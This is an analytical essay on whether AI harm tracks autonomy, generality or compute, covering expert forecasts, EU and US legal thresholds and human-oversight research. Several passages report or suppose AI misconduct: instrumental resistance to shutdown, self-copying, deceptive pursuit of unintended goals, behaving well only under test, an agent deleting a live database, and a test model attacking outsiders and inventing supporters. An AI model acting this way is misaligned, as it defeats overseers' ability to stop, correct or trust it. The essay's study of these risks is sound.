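An autonomous system can go on doing harm after the people behind it lose interest, run out of money, get caught or change their minds, any of which can end an attack directed by hand. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread by itself between computers and disrupted companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya was not AI, but it is good evidence that software can do enormous harm without generality, because it was extremely narrow.

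Autonomy is most dangerous when a system also resists being stopped. Knight's losses ended after 45 minutes because staff could shut the program down and the program could not prevent it. A system that could copy itself would be much harder to stop. If the number of copies doubled every day, removing 99% of them would set the system back by less than a week.

A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because being switched off would usually prevent it from finishing. This doesn't show how strongly real systems would act on that reason, or whether they could resist successfully.

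People can also make up for weak supervision by repairing the damage afterwards, but only if it can be repaired. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, partly because catching a problem a day later may be good enough for a corrupted experiment but not for a stolen copy of a model.

NotPetya also shows the limits of autonomy without generality. It could spread only by the methods its makers had built in, so defenders could block those methods. A system with broader skills might look for another way to spread.

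### Is the combination the real danger?

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to what this comparison has called capability. He thinks systems with one or two of these properties can be powerful tools that people still control, but a system with all three could replace people and escape their control.

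Each property removes a different obstacle to loss of control. A system without autonomy waits for a person to act on its advice, one without generality gets stuck on problems outside its field, and people can outmanoeuvre one that isn't intelligent enough. This is a stronger claim than the earlier one that each property multiplies the risk from the others. It implies that the risk could stay close to zero until all three are high, so incidents involving weaker systems would give little warning.

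Aguirre's argument is less convincing for catastrophes in general. An attacker can supply the autonomy by carrying out a chatbot's instructions, and a self-spreading program can do great damage without generality. The combination of autonomy and generality matters most when people have to stop the system itself rather than a person using it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) instead describe an agent by its intelligence, its goals and its affordances, meaning the actions available to it. They worry that a highly capable agent could acquire goals its developers never intended, including self-preservation, and then deceive people to pursue them.

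Scientist AI is a proposed non-agentic system that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system could speed up research. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

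Scientist AI would be both general and intelligent, so Bengio and colleagues evidently consider generality tolerable if the system has no goals. Their remedy also goes further than requiring human approval, which formally reduces an agent's autonomy but may not prevent the harm if the agent has goals and can deceive its reviewer.

Someone could still misuse a non-agentic system. A user could also turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out each answer. The proposal therefore depends on controlling how people use the system, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to sell agents.

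### Do deployment conditions matter more?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety does not depend mainly on the model. In one of their examples, someone asks a model to write a persuasive email. The email might be for marketing or phishing, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish the two, because the harmful part may be in a link or attachment that the attacker adds later. Email filters and web browsers can inspect that part, so they are better placed to block the attack.

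*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends the argument to catastrophic accidents by distinguishing capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable system has little power if its operators restrict its access, monitor it and can shut it off. The paper also predicts that organisations will require a system to perform reliably in minor roles before giving it important ones. A system that disastrously misread its instructions would therefore probably fail in a low-stakes role long before anyone gave it a critical one.

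Their argument fits much of the evidence on ordinary incidents, in which access to money or data determined how much could go wrong. Anthropic also thinks misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm when outside customers use its models than when the company uses them internally. Part of the difference presumably comes from what the company's own agents can access, although Anthropic also uses unreleased models internally.

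The argument from gradual trust is weaker because it assumes that good behaviour in minor roles predicts good behaviour in major ones. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Organisations also don't always wait for proof of reliability. PocketOS, for example, gave an agent access that let it delete the live data its customers depended on.

An attacker who misuses an AI system chooses how to deploy it and has no interest in restricting that deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by strengthening defences elsewhere, such as software security. For the most severe harms, Saeri and colleagues instead favour controls on the model itself, arguing that action by the firms deploying AI, or by its users, would come too late or on too small a scale. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether outside defences can improve as quickly as attackers' tools. That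 may be feasible for software flaws that a patch can fix, but it's harder for a biological attack, because people can't gain immunity as quickly as they can patch software.

### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

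None of the 24 risks is autonomy or generality as such, but three come close:

| Risk | Property it bears on | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Generality, through misuse | 3.49 | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | Autonomy, through actions nobody intended | No more than 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
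| Dangerous capabilities | Both | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |

"Business as usual" means organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" means they take cost-effective ones. The dangerous-capabilities category combines autonomy and generality because it covers skills such as weapons design and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident.

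The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a slightly higher chance of catastrophe than misalignment, but this is weak evidence that risk tracks generality. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the figure for misalignment, and some experts rated only one of the two risks. In addition, a misaligned system would need broad skills to do catastrophic harm, and someone could use an autonomous weapon that is quite narrow.

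The ratings also separate the risks poorly. The five highest mean severity scores differ by only 0.05, and the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. This may be partly because MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of any one of ten harms, such as deaths, financial losses or damage to democracy.

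Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel consists of specialists rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Those tournaments defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

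The record so far can't show who is right. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If that had been the true risk throughout the past decade, there would still have been a 62% chance of no catastrophe.

### Why METR judged present risk to be low

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

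The models include Mythos 5, which misbehaved most in the AI Security Institute's test, so the reviewers evidently didn't think high autonomy and generality were enough to make a catastrophe likely. This fits Aguirre's view that a third property, intelligence, also has to be high. It gives less support to the view that deployment conditions keep present systems safe, although better safeguards might still keep them safe.

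Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process. Their verdict is an informed judgement about particular models and doesn't measure how often such models would cause a catastrophe.

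If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if companies supervise them just as closely and use them for the same range of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. That makes it harder to notice when the protection has gone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

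AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to find out whether catastrophic risk tracks autonomy or generality. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for the review.

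## Which property legal thresholds should use

A legal threshold must use a property that people can measure and that predicts harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between these two requirements. A system's authority, for example, helps explain the size of many recorded losses, but nobody can measure it until someone decides how to deploy the system.

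### What present laws use

Generality, compute and use trigger different duties under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data.

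The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, but can argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

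The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists examples, including the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. In guidance on agents, the European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But this treats autonomy as a property of the model, so a designation would place the same duties on the developer whether its customers approved all of the model's actions or none of them.

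The EU AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its use. A system qualifies if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or law enforcement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore advises developers to ask what customers will foreseeably use an agent for, not whether the technology itself is high-risk.

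The EU has begun to enforce only some of these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). An amending law published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

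California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use both generality and training compute to set their thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate adopted the same definitions. A narrow system falls outside both laws however much compute its developer used. A general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to the EU's heavier duties but has none under either state law.

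Human supervision matters in the two state laws only for frontier models. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft or murder if a person did it. The incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order, described earlier, is a true autonomy threshold, because the level of automation determines which crashes a company has to report.

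| Rule | What triggers the duties | Role of autonomy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Generality, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | One of several grounds for designating a model | In force |
| EU, high-risk systems | A listed use or a safety role in a regulated product | Human oversight is a duty, not a trigger | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
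| California, SB 53 | Generality and more than 10²⁶ operations | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order | Level of driving automation | The trigger itself | In force |

Developers can now register under New York's RAISE Act, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

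### Four possible thresholds compared

| Threshold | When it can be measured | Who can measure it | How to get round it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before and during training | The developer, and perhaps its cloud provider | Distil a larger model, split up training or under-report | Narrow systems, small models and careless deployment |
| Measured generality | After training | The developer and outside testers | Make the model fail selected tests | Narrow systems, including autonomous ones |
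| Autonomy as deployed | Once the system is in use | The deploying firm, from its logs | Have someone approve everything without reading it | Misuse and harmful advice |
| Use or authority | Before the system goes live | The deploying firm | Declare a harmless use or split permissions between agents | Unlisted uses and misuse by outsiders |

Training compute is the easiest of these to quantify, but regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report it accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify the figures.

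Later changes to a model create another gap. The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 3 × 10²⁵. A company could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify that model without becoming its provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be well over the systemic-risk threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that all the compute thresholds also ignore the computing a model does when it answers.

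Measured generality is closer to what the EU and state definitions describe, but there is no agreed test for it. Suppose a law covered any model that could do at least 50 of 100 test tasks. A developer whose model could do 52 might train it to refuse three of them and escape the law, even if users could easily undo the change.

Autonomy depends on facts that the deploying firm knows best, such as which actions need approval and whether anyone monitors the system. A developer may see some of this if the model runs on its own servers, but none of it if customers run copies themselves. An autonomy threshold also misses harm that a person does with a system's help, because the person is the one who acts.

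Authority is easier to check in advance because an administrator can often list what a login lets an agent change. But a firm might replace one agent that can spend $5 million with five that can each spend $1 million, so a legal threshold would have to apply to the combined permissions of agents that work together.

Use is harder to define for a general agent, which may have no single purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that much of the EU's high-risk regime depends on how regulators interpret a system's "intended use". The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification only in May 2026.

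*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that developers can measure training compute reliably but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a model may track risk well but are difficult to collect. The paper also found that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some favour them, some would use them only alongside other measures, and others reject them.

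Regulators could also consider a model's reach, meaning how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, examines this criterion. Reach measures exposure, so it could identify models whose rare errors add up to a lot of harm. But it is unknown before release and doesn't measure how often a model makes errors.

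### Eight systems from recorded incidents

Some of the incidents described earlier show how differently the four thresholds work. Here, the compute threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, and the generality threshold is competence in several domains that require different abilities (G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale). A system meets the autonomy threshold if its actions take effect without prior approval. It meets the use-or-authority threshold if people use it in a sensitive area such as criminal justice, or if it can directly control a vehicle, trade a firm's capital or delete live data.

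| System and incident | Compute | Generality | Autonomy | Use or authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: misleading risk scores in court | No | No | No | Yes |
| Knight Capital's router: $460 million loss | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot: fatal crashes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cruise's driverless car: injured pedestrian | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ElevenLabs' voice generator: fake celebrity speech | No | No | No | No |
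| ChatGPT: phishing by state-backed hackers | Depends on the version | Yes | No | No |
| PocketOS's coding agent: deleted database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5: attacks on outsiders during a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if open internet access counts |
| **Systems caught** | 2 or 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 or 6 |

The compute column is partly guesswork because developers rarely publish how much training compute they used. The answers are probably right for the oldest and newest systems, since COMPAS and Knight's router needed hardly any training compute and the two Claude models are recent and advanced.

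The generality and autonomy thresholds together catch six of the eight. Only the use threshold catches COMPAS, and none of them catches the voice generator. The autonomy result also depends on where the threshold is set. At Level 3, where NHTSA's fuller reporting duties begin, it would miss Autopilot, even though many Autopilot drivers weren't supervising the car properly.

These eight cases are not a random sample, so the totals don't show how well each threshold would work in general. If three single-purpose deepfake tools replaced Knight's router and the two cars, an autonomy threshold would catch two systems instead of five, while a generality threshold would still catch three. The table also doesn't measure the burden of covering harmless systems. A law that applied to every AI system would catch all eight, but regulators couldn't inspect every system it covered.

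Nor does catching a system necessarily prevent the harm. Knight already had a legal duty to control its trading risks when its router failed.

### The case for compute and generality

Defenders of compute and generality thresholds could fairly object that the table tests those thresholds on the wrong harms. On a literal reading, none of the eight cases meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The law targets disasters that haven't happened yet. If such disasters account for most of the expected harm, a threshold that misses every ordinary incident could still be the most valuable one.

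Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will use before they train it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but that developers often discover these only after training a model or even after releasing it. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations knows beforehand that it will exceed the threshold, so regulators can require protection against theft before the model is finished. The paper adds that the burden is small, because only a few companies can afford such runs, and only once or twice a year.

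A model-level duty also applies before anyone adds autonomy. Suppose 10,000 firms build products on one model, and 500 of them later let it act without approval. With only an autonomy threshold, regulators would have to find those 500 firms, whereas a model threshold would require the developer to test the model as an agent before any firm could use it. This matters most when the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because the developer may never learn who uses it. The EU's rules for systemic-risk models already require developers to consider autonomous abilities and use in agents.

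CSET criticises compute as a predictor of harm, and compute becomes a worse predictor as training gets more efficient. At the rates of progress cited earlier, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁵ in seven months to just over two years. Its developer could then fall below both the state and EU thresholds.

Whether that is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. The European Commission wants its threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, which could mean raising it as the frontier advances. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. California's legislature accepted that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests keeping compute as the trigger but using capability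 tests to adjust the threshold. That would address this problem if regulators were willing to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

### The case for autonomy, and the problem of settings

An autonomy threshold puts the duty on whoever decided to remove the human check. It can cover old and narrow software, such as Knight's router, that no sensible compute threshold would reach. It also exempts the many uses of general models in which someone reads the output before acting on it. Most of the harmful field events in the Agent Incident Registry involved systems that acted without approval for each step, so an autonomy threshold would probably cover most of the agent failures that now become known.

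One objection to a legal threshold based on autonomy is that users can change a system's autonomy with a setting. A Claude Code user can stop approving actions in a moment, whereas a car owner can't easily turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 one. A firm could therefore cross the threshold several times a day and turn approval back on during inspections.

The law could base a developer's duties on the most autonomous mode its product offers. This is simple to check, but it would put nearly every coding agent in the top category, so the threshold would not separate careful deployments from careless ones. This threshold could still supplement a separate duty for the deploying firm, based on logs of what the agent actually did.

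The log-based duty should depend on whether an agent can take any highly damaging action without approval, not on the average level of supervision. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and a person approves 9,600 of them. Only 4% go unapproved, but one of those 400 could delete the company's database.

EU law already addresses changes made to a system after sale. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A legislature could apply the same rule to a firm that switches off approval for dangerous actions.

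Approval without real review is harder to deal with. A person who approves 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even without that workload. If approval alone exempted a firm, many firms would hire someone to approve everything. The threshold therefore needs to depend on how much damage the system could do, whether or not a person approves its actions, and the law needs to define effective oversight separately.

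### A layered design

Legislators don't have to choose one threshold for everything, because developers and deploying firms control different things. A layered law could give developers duties based on generality and deploying firms duties based on autonomy and authority:

| | Model layer | Deployment layer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The developer | The firm that deploys the system |
| What triggers them | Generality, with compute as a first screen | Autonomy combined with authority, or a listed use |
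| When they begin | Before a large training run | Before the system goes live, and after changes to permissions or supervision |
| Likely duties | Test for dangerous abilities, prevent theft and tell customers what the tests didn't cover | Cap losses, keep logs, provide effective oversight and report incidents |

For financial harm, the deployment trigger could be the most money a system might lose before someone stops it. The earlier formula for trading losses estimates this roughly as the smaller of r × T and C, where r is the rate of loss, T is the time until someone steps in, and C is the maximum loss. Less supervision raises T, and more authority raises r or C.

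Suppose the legal threshold is $100,000, and an agent with access to a $1 million account could lose $10,000 a minute. If a supervisor would stop it within five minutes, it could lose at most $50,000, so the duties don't apply. If it runs unwatched for ten hours overnight, it could empty the account, so the duties apply. The firm could legitimately avoid them by giving the agent an enforced limit of $50,000, because that would make the deployment safer.

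T would still be open to dispute, since a firm might claim its staff would react in five minutes when they would take an hour. Regulators could require a drill or disregard any supervision the firm hadn't tested. The formula also doesn't work for harms such as wrongful imprisonment or discrimination, so regulators would still need a list of sensitive uses.

Under this design, Knight would have had duties for its router, but there would have been no model developer to regulate. For a delivery company's chatbot, the duties would fall mostly on the model's developer. The PocketOS case would involve both layers, because Anthropic would have to test the model and PocketOS would have to control a login that could delete live customer data. The design would still not cover the fake celebrity speech, which impersonation laws would address better.

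The layers would need to share information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that checks before release can't prevent every incident, partly because some abilities are discovered only after deployment. Reports from deploying firms could show developers what their tests had missed. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and warn that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report a mistake. A layered law might therefore need both a confidential channel for near misses and compulsory reports of serious harm.

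### Costs and existing versions

The deployment layer would be much more expensive to run than the model layer. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a huge number of firms deploy agents, many of them too small to have compliance staff. Officials would also have to settle disputes about classification. The OECD's volunteers often disagreed about a system's autonomy, even though they had no financial stake in the answer.

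The EU's experience suggests that this can be slow. Its standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that high-risk systems need, which was one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

A company can also face several sets of duties at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a company that supplies a language-model tool to the police and must comply with the high-risk rules, data protection law and any national rules on police data. With two layers, each side may also assume that the other has dealt with a problem. PocketOS might rely on the developer's safety testing, while the developer might expect its customers to restrict permissions.

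The EU AI Act is the closest existing law to this design because it regulates both general models and particular uses. But its rules for particular uses depend on a system's purpose, and neither autonomy nor authority triggers the high-risk duties by itself. The US has parts of a deployment layer in separate industries, such as crash reporting based on autonomy and trading controls based on authority. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Raji and Bashir believe it is the only formal framework of its kind, but it is non-binding guidance.

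Researchers have also proposed parts of this design. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping compute as an early screen but accepts that it can't govern what happens after training. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* raises the possibility of thresholds that combine compute with test results. Such thresholds would strengthen the model layer.

None of these laws would clearly have covered the way PocketOS used its agent. Maintaining software for car rental companies is unlikely to count as a high-risk use in the EU, even after December 2027. The California and New York laws place duties on developers of frontier models, not on firms that give those models access to a live database.

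## Where human oversight reduces harm

Human review reduces harm only when reviewers prevent more harm than they cause, so harm doesn't always rise with autonomy. Suppose a system makes one harmful error per 1,000 actions, and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors but also turns one in every 500 correct actions into a harmful one. The reviewer removes 0.9 errors per 1,000 actions and adds about two, so the system would do less harm alone. If the system made 20 errors per 1,000 actions, the same reviewer would remove 18 and still add about two. Many wrong rejections only cause delay, which makes a reviewer's mistakes less harmful, but a more reliable system still needs a better reviewer for oversight to reduce harm.

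### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Automation can make the human part of a job harder, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The designer automates what is easy to automate and leaves the operator with the rest. The operator gets little practice, so their skills fade. When they have to take over, the process is probably behaving unusually, so they need more skill than usual.

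Operators who take over a process need to know what it has been doing. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

Watching for faults is difficult too. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The crashes of inattentive Autopilot drivers fit this account, although *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on how partial automation affects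 drivers' attention.

Firms often install a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggests that the process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators learn the least from everyday work.

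### Better routine work, worse recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It found a pattern called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails.

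The meta-analysis measured these relationships with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (the outcome always fell as the degree of automation increased) to 1 (the outcome always rose).

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

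The workload result falls just short of statistical significance. The trade-off was sharpest in experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. In those, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though at most six studies contributed to these figures. A system that recommends an action for a person to approve already does some of the choosing, so human approval may leave people with much of the difficulty Bainbridge described.

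Tau shows the direction of an effect but not its size, so it can't show whether the routine benefits outweigh the cost of failures. That depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose more automation cuts routine losses from $10 to $6 an hour but raises the cost of each failure from $1,000 to $5,000. The added automation then reduces total losses if the system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, and increases them if it fails more often.

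Most of the experiments used students doing simplified tasks, and only three of the 18 used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested how the degree of automation affected licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and their performance after a failure did not worsen.

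Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks. In the study, a valve failed while the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and good automation should help people handle a broken valve. The study also measured whether crews knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current readings. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect.

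These objections weaken the nuclear study but don't show that the effect occurs in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still unknown. In an earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning take up Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If that view is right, more laboratory experiments on simple tasks won't settle whether the effect occurs in real control rooms.

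### Two listeners for every voice match

People assigned to check a system's output can also fail to prevent harm. In 2014, a BBC documentary exposed organised cheating in an English test that foreign students could take to get UK visas. Stand-ins were taking the speaking test for candidates. The test's provider, Educational Testing Service (ETS), used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under different names. Two trained listeners then independently checked each match.

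Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97% of recordings and reviewers still confirmed more than half of the flagged recordings as invalid. She suspects automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion.

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests worldwide, or 88%. The 97% figure is the share of UK tests that ETS eventually classed as invalid or questionable. The listeners who checked the software's matches rejected 42% of them because they had some doubt.

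Their doubts rarely led to a test being cleared, however. ETS classed 58% of UK tests as invalid and 39% as questionable, and cleared only 2,222 out of about 58,000. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results if it could confirm their identities. People with questionable results kept their visas but had to take another test and attend an interview to extend them.

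Nobody had measured how often the software or the listeners were wrong. ETS ran no pilot for this test and had no control group. It could have mixed in recordings of people known to be genuine and counted how many of those people the listeners called cheats. Without such a check, experts had to guess how many people the software had misclassified. One hired by the National Union of Students thought it might be up to 2,000, while the Home Office's expert put the number below 350. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

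Large-scale cheating did take place, and courts convicted 25 organisers. But 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level required for study in the UK, which would be odd if fluent stand-ins had spoken for them. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it lost and found that the person had proved their innocence in 17% of them, and that the Home Office had failed to prove cheating in 57%.

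The Home Office acted on ETS's results for two years without expert assurance that the method worked. The five officials it sent to see the process had no expertise in voice recognition. Each organisation could therefore cite a human check, but none of them knew how many innocent people those checks would protect.

Reviewers may also see a mistake and still not correct it. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Doctors make the final decision, but many states require them to consult the tool's database, and police in some states can search it without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore follow the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine they need.

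### Should laws rely on human oversight?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work makes an algorithm seem safer than it is and helps vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. The language-test case fits the second criticism particularly well.

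Green's argument is about government decisions, and human review has worked in other settings. In the AI Security Institute's test, a volunteer maintainer refused malicious code from an agent, even though the agent had invented supporters to add pressure. A maintainer knows the project, can take as long as necessary and loses little by refusing, whereas the doctors who use NarxCare risk their careers if they disagree with it.

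Good design can also give reviewers better information. Slides from NASA suggest that transparency can reduce the extra problems that come with high automation, because people who can see what a system is doing are more aware of the situation. This remedy is plausible, but Hoffmann points out that explanations of an AI system's output have sometimes made people rely on it even more.

Green's objection is therefore strongest against laws that assume oversight works. A firm can test its reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this with its professional testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands. Another firm's reviewers might do better or worse, but Anthropic's experience shows that the test is practical.

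### Five ways to oversee a system

Human approval is only one way to limit harm, and some of the alternatives depend much less on a person's attention:

| Method | What it catches | What happens as volume grows | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Errors visible before the action | Reviewers rush or approve without reading | Narrow systems with few, high-stakes actions |
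| Monitoring, with power to interrupt | Slow or repeated errors | Several systems need attention at once | Narrow systems with clear signs of trouble |
| Limiting authority | Any single action above the limit | Small losses add up | Both, though a general system needs more limits |
| Making actions reversible | Errors that someone notices in time | Later work builds on the error | Both, if the effects stay inside one system |
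| Reviewing samples afterwards | Common and persistent errors | More rare errors go unseen | Narrow systems with many similar actions |

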